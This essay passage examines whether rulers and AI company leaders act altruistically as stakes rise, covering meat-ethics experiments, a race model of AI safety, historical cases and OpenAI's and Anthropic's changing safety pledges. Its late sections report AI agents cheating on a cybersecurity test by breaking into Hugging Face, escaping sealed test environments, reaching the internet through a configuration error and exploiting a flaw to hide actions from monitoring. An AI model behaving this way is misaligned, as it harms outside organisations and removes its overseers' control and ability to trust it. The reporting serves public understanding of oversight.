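We can't tell from this evidence how any particular ethicist would have behaved without studying ethics. Unusually selfish people might have been drawn to the subject and improved by it until they were average, though nothing in the data suggests this. The measures also mostly concern small courtesies and habits. But the ethicists chose to reflect and were good at it, and many reached demanding conclusions. The comparison therefore bears mainly on the last of the four steps, and suggests that people can complete the first three without behaving much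 differently.

### Students who read about meat

An experiment can test more directly whether moral arguments change what people do. For *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer divided 1,332 students in large philosophy classes at a Californian university into two groups. One group read a ten-page article against eating meat and discussed it for 50 minutes. The other did the same with an article on charitable giving. Singer, a philosopher well known for defending vegetarianism, and Cokelet expected students in the first group to buy substantially less meat, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change.

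Singer and Cokelet were closer to the truth. The researchers obtained receipts for 13,642 campus purchases by 495 of the students. Before the class, 52% of purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat in both groups. Afterwards, the share fell to 45% among students whose class had covered meat and stayed at 52% among the others. A second test with restaurant vouchers found no difference, but only a third of students used their vouchers.

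All the teaching assistants who led the discussions of meat were vegetarians, and many students had watched a film about factory farms, so the argument itself may not have caused the change. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, therefore repeated the experiment with assistants with varied diets, and showed the film to only half the students. Meat fell from 51% to 42% of larger purchases, but stayed level among students who had not taken the classes. These figures come from only 113 students. The share who called eating factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37% to 54%. The film made no detectable difference to students' opinions, though it may have strengthened the effect on what they bought.

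Just before the class ended, 39% of students pledged to avoid factory-farmed meat for the next 24 hours. Some students seem to have accepted that eating it was wrong but been unwilling to give it up for a day, as an externalist would expect.

The change may not last, either. The same paper describes an experiment by Jalil and colleagues (2020), who taught economics students about meat's effects on the climate and health. The share of the students' meals with meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then slowly returned to roughly its earlier level by the end of the academic year.

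There is less evidence that arguments for giving money away are effective. In the 2020 experiment, the students who studied charity read an article in which Singer argues that it is wrong to spend hundreds of dollars on luxuries when the money could save a life. Afterwards they were *less* likely than the other group to say they planned to avoid spending large amounts on luxuries. These were stated plans, not donations. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that the article may have provoked the students or made them realise how much they would have to give up. *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, 2013), a short review of earlier research, covers two studies of donations to student charities and two of honesty in the laboratory. Together they suggest that ethics teaching had no overall effect, but Schwitzgebel considers them too few to support a conclusion.

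Perhaps the argument about meat worked better because acting on it required less sacrifice. A student who buys a cheese quesadilla instead of a burger gives up very little, and a ruler who owned more than the world now produces could help people at a similarly small sacrifice. In that respect the meat experiments are encouraging. But the students read the article because their instructors assigned it, and nobody could require a ruler with secure power to read it. The experiments supply the first step of the argument and part of the second, which are the steps where a ruler seems most likely to stop.

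### Moral progress

History seems to provide evidence on a much larger scale that reflection makes people more altruistic. Over the past few centuries, people have come to condemn slavery, to accept that women have equal rights, and to value democracy so widely that most dictatorships now pretend to be democratic. Education spread over the same period. If people's values improved because they learned more and thought harder, the values of a ruler who could learn and think without limit should improve even further.

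Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this weak evidence. We judge past values by modern ones, so history would look like progress however values had changed. They also describe other possible causes of the change. Liberal societies may have spread because they did better economically, in which case the trend could end once human labour has no economic value. Countries may also have adopted one another's values to make trade easier and war less likely.

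Pressure can even produce sincere belief. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the United States government pressed it to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a divine revelation against new plural marriages, and today most Mormons disapprove of polygamy. They are presumably sincere, but that doesn't show that moral reflection changed the Church's position.

A more direct problem is that the people being wronged brought about much of this progress. They argued, but they also marched, went on strike and built political movements. A secure ruler can ignore a strike by people whose work she doesn't need, and no protest can remove her, so the people she wrongs could only try to persuade her. Arguments have sometimes persuaded people who had little to gain, as in Britain's campaign against the slave trade, so pressure can't explain all moral progress. But nobody knows how much of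 that progress would have happened without pressure.

If growing wisdom drove moral progress, it should also have helped victims who can't organise. Animals are the clearest case, and people now treat them worse, on a far larger scale. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 it was killing over 70 billion land animals a year. Many people may care more about animals than their great-grandparents did, but they can also afford much more meat.

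A ruler may one day have power over beings who are even less able to object. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people could design digital minds that never complain and even enjoy serving, although their servitude might still be bad. The ruler would then have to question that servitude on her own initiative.

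## What altruism costs among rivals

Suppose the ruler does question it and decides to free her digital minds, while a rival keeps his at work. She would lose their labour and become weaker than a rival who may want what she has. An actor who shows restraint among rivals gives them an advantage, and that advantage is worth more when there is more to win.

Say a ruler can spend $1 million on a precaution that spares strangers $100 million of harm. If she values a stranger's dollar at five cents, sparing them is worth $5 million to her, so she takes the precaution. But the precaution takes time, and the delay lowers her chance of beating her rival by one percentage point. If winning is worth $100 million to her, the delay costs her another $1 million, and she still goes ahead. If winning is worth $10 billion, the delay costs her $100 million, and she would take the precaution only if she valued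 strangers' money slightly more than her own.

Restraint can also do less good among rivals. A country that refuses to sell a weapon protects nobody if another country sells it instead. Its leader may care about the victims and still sell because the victims would suffer either way, but a leader who doesn't care about them can give the same reason.

### Trading caution for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is random, between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses its level of caution, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Its score is its capability minus its caution, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

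A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. Take the case where no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If one of n teams cuts its caution by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s·e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains s·e·ε/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

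s = μ ÷ (e·n)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team is fully cautious. When μ is 2 and e is 1, teams take every precaution if there are two of them, but if there are five, each chooses a caution of 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for all three levels of knowledge, with μ at 2.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
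|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually means more risk, because a team that will probably lose anyway gives up little by cutting corners. More surprisingly, risk also rises when every team knows where the others stand. The most capable team then always wins, but to stay ahead it must limit its caution to its lead divided by e. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.3, it runs a 70% risk of disaster.

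When each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones take the risks. A disaster is then likely only if all the teams are weak, so extra teams can make the race safer when capability matters a great deal. With the importance of capability (μ) at 5 and enmity (e) at 0.5, the risk of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five. Full openness about capability can be safer than private knowledge if capability matters little and enmity is low.

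Altruism affects the model through e, which it can raise or lower. Someone who wants people to do well whoever is in charge has a low e. Two devout rulers who each believe the other's faith would ruin humanity have an e close to 1, even if neither wants anything for herself. They will race as recklessly as two egoists, perhaps more, since egoists might agree to split the profits.

Rising stakes probably raise e as well. A company that loses the race to build a better search engine still operates in much the same world, but a government that loses a race for permanent military supremacy may be at the winner's mercy. The model's teams cut corners when a rival's victory becomes worse relative to their own, but they would behave exactly as before if success and disaster both became a thousand times more important to everyone.

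Armstrong and colleagues leave agreements out of their model, though they suggest that teams could build trust, share technology or merge. Binding agreements can do more than make rivals careful.

### A levy that every ruler would sign

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, imagines a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble cares about herself as much as about all the peasants together, so one peasant's welfare counts for a millionth of her own. But she is 10,000 times richer than a peasant, and he gets about 10,000 times as much good from a dollar. She therefore values a dollar for him at 10,000 ÷ 1,000,000 of a dollar for herself, or one cent, so no noble gives anything.

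Now let the nobles be 1,000 rulers who can sign a binding treaty. A levy of $1 each raises $1,000 for the poor. Every ruler values that at 1,000 × $0.01 = $10 and pays only $1 for it, so she wants the treaty even though she would never have given the dollar alone. If n rulers each value a dollar for the poor at k dollars of their own, the levy is worth signing whenever

n × k > 1

Here it takes more than 100 rulers, none of whom has to become any kinder.

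The treaty has to be binding because each ruler would still rather not pay. If the other 999 pay and she doesn't, she gets $9.99 worth of good, compared with a net gain of $9 if she pays too.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) finds no voluntary contract that reliably solves this problem. If a contract takes effect only when everyone signs, a single confused or spiteful ruler can block it. If 90% is enough, each ruler hopes to be among the 10% who don't contribute. With advanced technology, a ruler might even alter her own mind to stop caring about the poor so that she would be left out of the deal. Forethought concludes that governments with the power to tax are the best method available. Rulers with secure power have no government above them, so they would first have to create one and give up some of that security.

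Christiano's argument also requires altruistic motives in the strict sense. A ruler who wants the poor to eat gains from every dollar they receive, whoever gives it. If she only enjoys being generous, she gains nothing from other people's dollars, and the levy costs her more than it is worth to her.

Dai suspected that most people are closer to the second kind. He asked, in the discussion under Christiano's essay, why governments that negotiate over pollution and weapons have done so little together about poverty. Rich countries have a target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid, but Dai saw no sign that it had influenced what they gave. Christiano replied that international coordination is weak on most subjects, so its weakness on poverty is little evidence about motives. But he agreed that Americans don't want to spend very much on aid.

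### Britain and the slave trade

Britain had more to lose than any other country when it banned its slave trade in 1807. Its ships had carried 52% of the people transported between 1791 and 1805, and its colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar. Kaufmann and Pape estimate in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) that the campaign to end the trade everywhere then cost Britain about 1.8% of national income a year for sixty years and led to about 5,000 British deaths. Sullivan puts the deaths at around 2,000 in *Britain's War Against the Slave Trade*, but he counts only seamen, while Kaufmann and Pape include soldiers and officials.

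Most of the 1.8% is an estimate of lost trade and higher sugar prices, which depends on how much Britain would otherwise have earned. The patrols, diplomacy and compensation to slave owners came to only 0.14% of national income a year. Even so, the government made large sacrifices. The compensation alone was about 5% of a year's GDP, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). At the peak, more than 14% of the Royal Navy's ships were hunting slave ships.

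Britain's rivals gained much of what it gave up. In the 35 years after Britain banned the slave trade, sugar production fell by nearly 25% in the British West Indies and rose by more than 210% in competing slave economies. Slave traders sailed under other countries' flags. Slave ships still carried about 525,000 people per decade across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850, whereas the patrols freed about 150,000 in total.

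Historians have looked for selfish motives behind British abolition. Mullen (2021), in *Henry Dundas*, mentions the decline of the West Indian economy and the belief in free labour as forces that made abolition convenient, alongside the resistance of enslaved people. Kaufmann and Pape reject the idea that Britain was abandoning a declining industry, since sugar production had reached a record in 1805. The naval bases in West Africa had almost no use at the time beyond supporting the anti-slavery patrols, and opponents publicised the costs. A recent study by Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, summarised by Marginal Revolution, found that ideology best explained how members of Parliament voted on ending the patrols.

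But people can act on principle without an altruistic motive. Most Britons thought slavery immoral by the mid-eighteenth century, yet for decades hardly anyone acted against it. Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change* describes individuals who were horrified by what they learned and then carried on as before. According to Kaufmann and Pape, the people who did act were mainly Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, who saw slavery as one of several evils for which God would punish the nation. Someone could fight slavery to spare the nation this punishment without caring about Africans, though she may care about them too.

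The politicians had even less need to care about the cause itself. Dissenters in the three largest sects made up only about 3.5% of adults in 1807 and 6% by the mid-1830s, but at several points the main parties were so evenly matched that they needed the abolitionists' support. Ministers who paid for the campaign were therefore partly protecting their own positions.

The case also complicates Christiano's argument, because Britain took on the burden without a binding agreement. Kaufmann and Pape suggest that sharing the burden can weaken a country's resolve, since people start asking whether they are doing more than their share. Britons who faced foreign opposition eventually took pride in setting an example for the world instead. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) gives more weight to cooperation and describes the treaties against the slave trade as one of the first international treaty regimes.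 Those treaties helped, but Britain never obtained the right to search every country's ships, and it ended much of the trade by force. After 1845 its navy seized Brazilian slave ships, and in 1850 Brazil, by then the largest market, passed a law against the trade.

Britain could safely act alone partly because it had by far the strongest navy, so no rival could turn the lost sugar profits into a threat to its survival. But Britain would pay only so much. Its consumers paid an extra £5 million or more a year for sugar grown by free workers, until Parliament equalised the duties in 1846 and let in slave-grown sugar on the same terms.

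Kaufmann and Pape chose Britain's campaign because it was the most expensive case of its kind they could find. By comparison, rich countries' aid without commercial strings averaged 0.23% of national income between 1975 and 1996. The campaign shows that states can make large moral sacrifices among rivals, but it is weak evidence of how often they do.

### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic weapons. The American government neither made this threat nor attacked.

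Some evidence suggests that moral scruples helped keep the United States from using atomic bombs again after Nagasaki. After that bombing, President Truman ordered that no more be dropped without his approval, and a cabinet member recorded him saying that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. But the United States also had practical reasons for restraint. It had very few bombs in the first years, its public wanted the troops home, and the Soviet army might have overrun western Europe in response to an attack. So leaders without scruples might have made the same choice.

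The Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations in June 1946, looks more like Christiano's treaty. An international authority would control uranium and all dangerous atomic plants, inspect every country, and make sure violators were punished, and no government could veto the punishment. Once these controls were working, the United States would give up its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy the bombs first, settle the controls afterwards, and keep its veto.

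The two governments could have made these proposals even if both sincerely preferred a world without atomic bombs. Suppose each values such a world at 100, an arms race at 40, and being the only side without bombs at 0. A government would then disarm first only if it believed the other was more than 40% likely to follow. If being the only side without bombs would be a catastrophe, worth −200, it would need to be more than 80% sure. The worse it would be to disarm alone, the more confident even a well-meaning government must be that the other will follow.

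Either side may also have been insincere. The United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the talks, and in August it passed a law that cut off atomic cooperation even with Britain, its wartime partner. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. The American offer was real, but the United States would have given up nothing until the rest of the world had submitted to inspection. The offer could therefore have come from a government that wanted peace or from one that wanted to prolong its monopoly.

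### Vaccines and COVAX

The World Health Organization and two vaccine alliances set up COVAX in 2020 to share out COVID-19 vaccines fairly, with donors paying for the doses that went to poor countries. COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered less than half that number. By then, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a first dose, while most adults in rich countries had been fully vaccinated.

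Governments could join COVAX and still buy vaccines for themselves, which was a serious weakness in it as a levy. Rich countries signed contracts with manufacturers early, and some ordered several doses for every resident. Canada did so and also took doses from COVAX. A health minister who wanted to leave vaccines for poorer countries couldn't be sure those countries would get them, since another rich country might buy them first. Holding back would have disadvantaged her own citizens somewhat and perhaps helped nobody.

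A binding rule might have changed this. Governments could have agreed, for example, that none would vaccinate healthy young adults until health workers everywhere had been offered a dose. Many voters who objected to their own country going last might have accepted a rule that applied to every country. The shortfall also had causes other than hoarding. COVAX had little money when the early contracts were signed, factories couldn't make enough doses, and India restricted exports from COVAX's main supplier in the spring of 2021, when its own people were dying in huge numbers.

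Donors eventually gave COVAX more than $10 billion, and it had supplied nearly 2 billion doses when it closed at the end of 2023. Governments became much more generous with doses after offering them to their own citizens, as the satiation argument predicts. Other motives would explain the timing just as well. Donated doses could slow the spread of new variants and win influence in countries that China and Russia were also supplying. Some arrived close to their expiry date, when they were worth little to the donor.

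Accountability worked against foreigners here because leaders answered to voters who wanted vaccines, and people in Malawi could not vote those leaders out. In Britain's campaign against the slave trade, accountability helped foreigners because a determined group of voters had taken up their cause.

### One ruler or many

Herd thinks one ruler with an obedient AI would be safer than many rivals who each had one. In an earlier essay, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, he imagines that many people have obedient AIs that can improve themselves. Any of them could tell their AI to hide, build up its strength and attack, and whoever did this first would probably win. The rivals would have only one round, so nobody could reward cooperation or punish betrayal later. Decent people would hesitate to order mass destruction, so the worst person would attack first.

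If each person with such an AI has a 2% chance of being willing to attack, the chance that at least one is willing is 10% among five people and 64% among fifty. But this growing risk favours a single ruler only if one attacker can defeat everyone else. If the others can defend themselves, one bad actor among fifty controls a fiftieth of the power, whereas a bad sole ruler controls all of it.

A reader of the essay objected that if striking first reliably wins, the first person to get such an AI could easily stop anyone else from building one, so the dangerous crowd of rivals would never form. Herd answers that stopping others might be possible but bloody, so well-meaning people would put it off until someone worse acted. He concedes that a handful of governments might survive as rivals for a while, as the nine countries with nuclear weapons have so far.

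The case for many actors starts from Christiano's levy. Forethought compares how much would go to shared moral aims under a single ruler, under many people acting separately, and under many people who can bind one another. The table applies this comparison, with invented preferences, to $10 billion held either by one person or by 1,000 people with $10 million each.

| What each person wants | One owner gives | 1,000 owners give separately | 1,000 owners give under a binding levy |
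|---|---|---|---|
| Private wants fade, with a stopping point of $10 million | 99.9% | 0% | 99.9% |
| Private wants never fade, and a dollar for others is worth one cent | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Private wants end abruptly at $10 million, and a dollar for others is worth a twentieth of a cent | 99.9% | 0% | 0% |
| She always gives 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The first row uses the satiation formula from earlier, so a single owner keeps $10 million. Under the levy, each dollar that one of the 1,000 owners gives brings $999 more from the others, so she stops spending on herself at $10,000, and together the owners also keep $10 million. In the second row, a single owner never gives, and only a binding agreement makes anyone generous. In the third, the owners have too many private wants and too little concern for others for the levy to be worthwhile. In every row, owners who act separately give no more than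 a single owner does, so dividing wealth among people who can't bind one another may be the worst arrangement for everybody else.

The levy also depends on people sharing some moral aims, and on those aims being good. A thousand rulers who all mildly wanted to punish heretics could agree to spend heavily on that. Rulers can also be influenced by threats. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that someone could threaten to mistreat animals to extract resources from people who care about them. A blackmailer can demand more from a ruler who cares more. If rivals carried out even a small share of such threats, the harm could outweigh what everyone gained from cooperating.

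Herd's conclusion therefore depends on attackers having the advantage, on agreements being impossible to enforce, and on the sole ruler probably being decent. The case for many actors depends on someone being able to enforce agreements and prevent threats without taking over. The historical cases partly support Herd's doubts about enforcement, since the Baruch Plan failed and COVAX bound hardly anyone. But taxation within countries shows that large numbers of people can bind themselves through a government that has more force than any of them.

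That suggests separating two questions that both sides tend to combine: how many people control a powerful AI, and how many have a say in what it does. Herd thinks a small cooperative group in charge of one AI would probably be safer than a single person, because a very bad member would have less chance of getting full control. But such a group would do little for generosity on its own. If five rulers each value a dollar for the poor at one cent, a levy of $1 each gives each ruler only five cents' worth of benefit for the dollar they pay, so they won't agree to it. Herd thinks it would be much better for the group to take its direction from a democratic system. Millions of people could then vote for the levy without each needing an AI that could start a war.

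## How AI companies have acted as the stakes rose

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both promised early on to put the public's safety ahead of winning. They had little money to lose then, and their systems could do little harm. All three kinds of stakes have risen since. The companies can earn far more by pressing ahead, their systems can hurt far more people, and their leaders control more of what happens next. If the slope claim is true of these leaders, they should have become more willing to make sacrifices.

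This is an imperfect test of altruism because accountability has risen along with the stakes. By late 2026 federal investigators were looking into the industry and California had sued OpenAI, so better conduct could be a response to pressure. Competition has also become fiercer, which could worsen conduct without any change in the leaders' motives.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and wrote in its 2018 charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, to benefit everyone. It worried that companies close to AGI would race each other and skip safety precautions, so it promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start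 helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

This promise was cheap in 2018. Suppose OpenAI then had a 5% chance of ever having to step aside, and doing so would have cost it $1 billion. The promise's expected cost was then $50 million. If the chance later rose to 30% and the loss to $500 billion, the expected cost would be $150 billion. To stand by the promise throughout, the company would have to be willing to give up 3,000 times as much on average as in 2018.

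Eight years later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), published *Our principles*, whose five principles don't include the promise. He expects that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments and rival projects on safety problems before going further, but he doesn't say what would trigger this. Euronews (2026) took the change to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman also promises to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles change, but he doesn't mention the missing clause.

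The clause may never have been worth much, because OpenAI itself would have decided whether a rival shared its values and was safe enough. If it never found a rival that qualified, it could have kept the promise without helping anyone.

Euronews also quotes a blog post in which Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things". He proposes sharing the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. That is an argument against relying on any leader's altruism, including his own.

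### Promises about money

OpenAI once capped its investors' returns, with the first investors receiving at most 100 times what they put in. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says that without the cap, the company might chase unlimited profit and risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous.

Once an investor who put in $10 million under that cap has a stake worth $1 billion, she gains nothing from a risky release that might double the company's value, but she could still lose everything if it goes wrong. She therefore has a selfish reason to be careful.

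OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025. Investors and employees now hold ordinary shares, while the original nonprofit keeps control and received about a quarter of the company. OpenAI says that it couldn't otherwise raise the money it needed, and that its nonprofit can now spend far more on the public than before. Both may be true, but OpenAI had described the cap as a protection against its own incentives, and it removed the cap when those incentives were much stronger.

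Critics have given more weight to a change in the wording of OpenAI's mission statement. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company dropped "safely" when it restructured. This is weak evidence, because the mission in OpenAI's 2018 charter didn't contain the word either.

The founders have made personal promises too. Altman signed the Giving Pledge in 2024. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that all of its co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Most of that wealth is in shares of a private company, so it is too early to say whether they will keep that pledge. Most Giving Pledge signatories who have died gave away less than they had promised.

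A pledge to give away 80% of her fortune may not make a founder more cautious. Every extra billion dollars her company earns her would mean $800 million more for charity, so she has an altruistic reason to race as well as a selfish one. The pledge also leaves her in control of the company.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2023 the company published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of danger and the protections each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, was that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily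 pause training" if safety work falls behind.

Anthropic kept the part of this promise that came due first. In May 2025 it introduced stricter protections against people using its models to make chemical and biological weapons, including filters on what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic (2026) says it was able to do this alone and at reasonable cost. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy.

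In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. It gave three reasons:

- Its tests couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't establish that the risk was high.
- Governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness.
- One company might be unable to provide the protections that the highest levels would require. The research organisation RAND considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

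Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports a company statement that cited "heightened competition".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the pledge with two narrower commitments to delay, both concerning models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If every rival with such a model has strong protections, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good.

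Neither commitment applies when the race is close and a rival is careless, which is when Anthropic would lose the most by stopping. The first commitment makes caution depend on the size of the lead, as in the race model.

Whether Anthropic broke its word is disputed. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it did. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, and it issued eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026. But if a company can rewrite a promise whenever it likes, others can treat the promise only as a statement of what the company currently intends. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but this does not commit it to pausing under any circumstances.

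Anthropic at least rewrote the policy openly. It could have kept the pledge and defined the higher levels so loosely that it never had to stop, but it says this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. A company that cared only about its image might well have loosened the definitions instead.

### Whether staying in the race makes it safer

Anthropic's main defence is that the public cares about the total risk from all AI companies. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research.

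Suppose the chance of a disaster is 2% if Anthropic builds the most powerful AI first and 5% if a rival does. If Anthropic races, it has a 40% chance of being first, so the overall risk is 3.8%. If it drops out, the risk is 5%, so a purely altruistic leader would keep racing.

But another strong competitor may also make everyone else hurry. If Anthropic's presence adds 1.5 percentage points to the risk no matter who wins, the overall risk rises to 5.3%, and people would be safer without Anthropic in the race. With these invented figures, staying in is the better choice only if it adds less than 1.2 points. Nobody knows the true figure, and Anthropic's leaders have a large financial stake in the answer.

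The leaders of any company can do this calculation and treat their own company as the careful one. The argument is also weaker against a pause of a few months than against leaving the race, because a pause is much less drastic. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It gave up the pledge in anticipation of a sacrifice it had not yet had to make.

### Pauses after the break-ins

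In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had escaped from supposedly sealed test environments and got into outside organisations' systems.

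OpenAI then paused some of its most valuable work. For two weeks it stopped using reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for doing well at tasks) on the models it meant to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold after that. The company said the tighter security had caused significant costs and delays. New monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

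In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company paused training of its most capable models again. It set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that some agents reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

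The public learned of this on 23 October. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, had reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems that they found in a separate review. Agents could have used one weakness to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the nonprofits it had patched the flaws that affected its live safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the nonprofits had not verified this.

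The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is somewhat better evidence of concern for others than the pauses, because OpenAI acted before the public could use the model. But the decision could also have been commercial, because business customers would be reluctant to buy an AI that exceeds its instructions.

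OpenAI delayed telling Australia about a breach involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Prompt notice mainly helps whoever runs the breached system and embarrasses the company, so a delay counts against an altruistic motive more clearly than a pause counts in favour of one. How much the delay counts depends on what OpenAI already knew, since it may have needed time to find out what its agents had done. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

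### Why a pause reveals so little about motives

Suppose a pause costs a company $300 million. Any one of these considerations could justify it:

- Liability. The pause lowers the chance of paying $20 billion in damages by two percentage points, which is worth $400 million.
- Security. Agents that can escape from a test could also leak the company's secrets or wreck its systems. The pause lowers the chance of a $40 billion loss by one point, which is again worth $400 million.
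- Altruism. The pause spares strangers $8 billion of expected harm, and the company's leaders value a stranger's dollar at five cents, so it is worth $400 million to them as well.

A company whose leaders cared nothing for strangers would pause for either of the first two reasons. If the pause was equally likely with and without altruistic motives, then by Bayes' rule it should not change an observer's estimate of how likely those motives are.

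The fear of liability turned out to be reasonable. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI's leaders didn't know in August that this suit would come, but a competent lawyer could have warned them of something like it.

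If a company kept training paused after it had secured its own systems and reduced its legal risk, that would be evidence of altruism, because a selfish company would start again at that point. An altruistic company would also start again if it thought the fixes were good enough, so OpenAI's quick return to training doesn't show its motive either.

### The calls to slow down

After researchers left Anthropic and warned publicly about the dangers, Amodei called in September for the industry to develop AI more slowly. Altman agreed the same day. A leader gives up very little by asking everyone to slow down, and a company near the front may gain if its rivals agree to hold their positions. A mildly altruistic leader would also ask everyone to slow down, for the same reason that Christiano's nobles would agree to a levy.

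Amodei's essay contained one unilateral commitment by Anthropic, to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

At the end of September, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators. President Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators or how much they could see.

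METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models months before the Hugging Face incident. In May, METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report. The companies gave up much less by taking these steps than they would by pausing training, but no scandal had forced them to act.

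### What the evaluators may see

The two companies made the same pledge on the same day and then carried it out differently.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says a METR team began receiving employee-like access in October. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* says the team has six people. Anthropic's staff may tell the team almost anything except user data, legal matters and details of how the models are built. The company can ask METR to redact information in categories set beforehand, but it can't stop METR from publishing.

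*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that even this is no real check. METR has few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw the access whenever it likes, which a bank can't do to its supervisor. Anthropic's first named evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, is more obviously compromised, because Anthropic pays it for the work and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that people in this role should have no other significant business with the company they evaluate.

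OpenAI's version came in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, which cover less than Altman's pledge implied:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models work against their developers.
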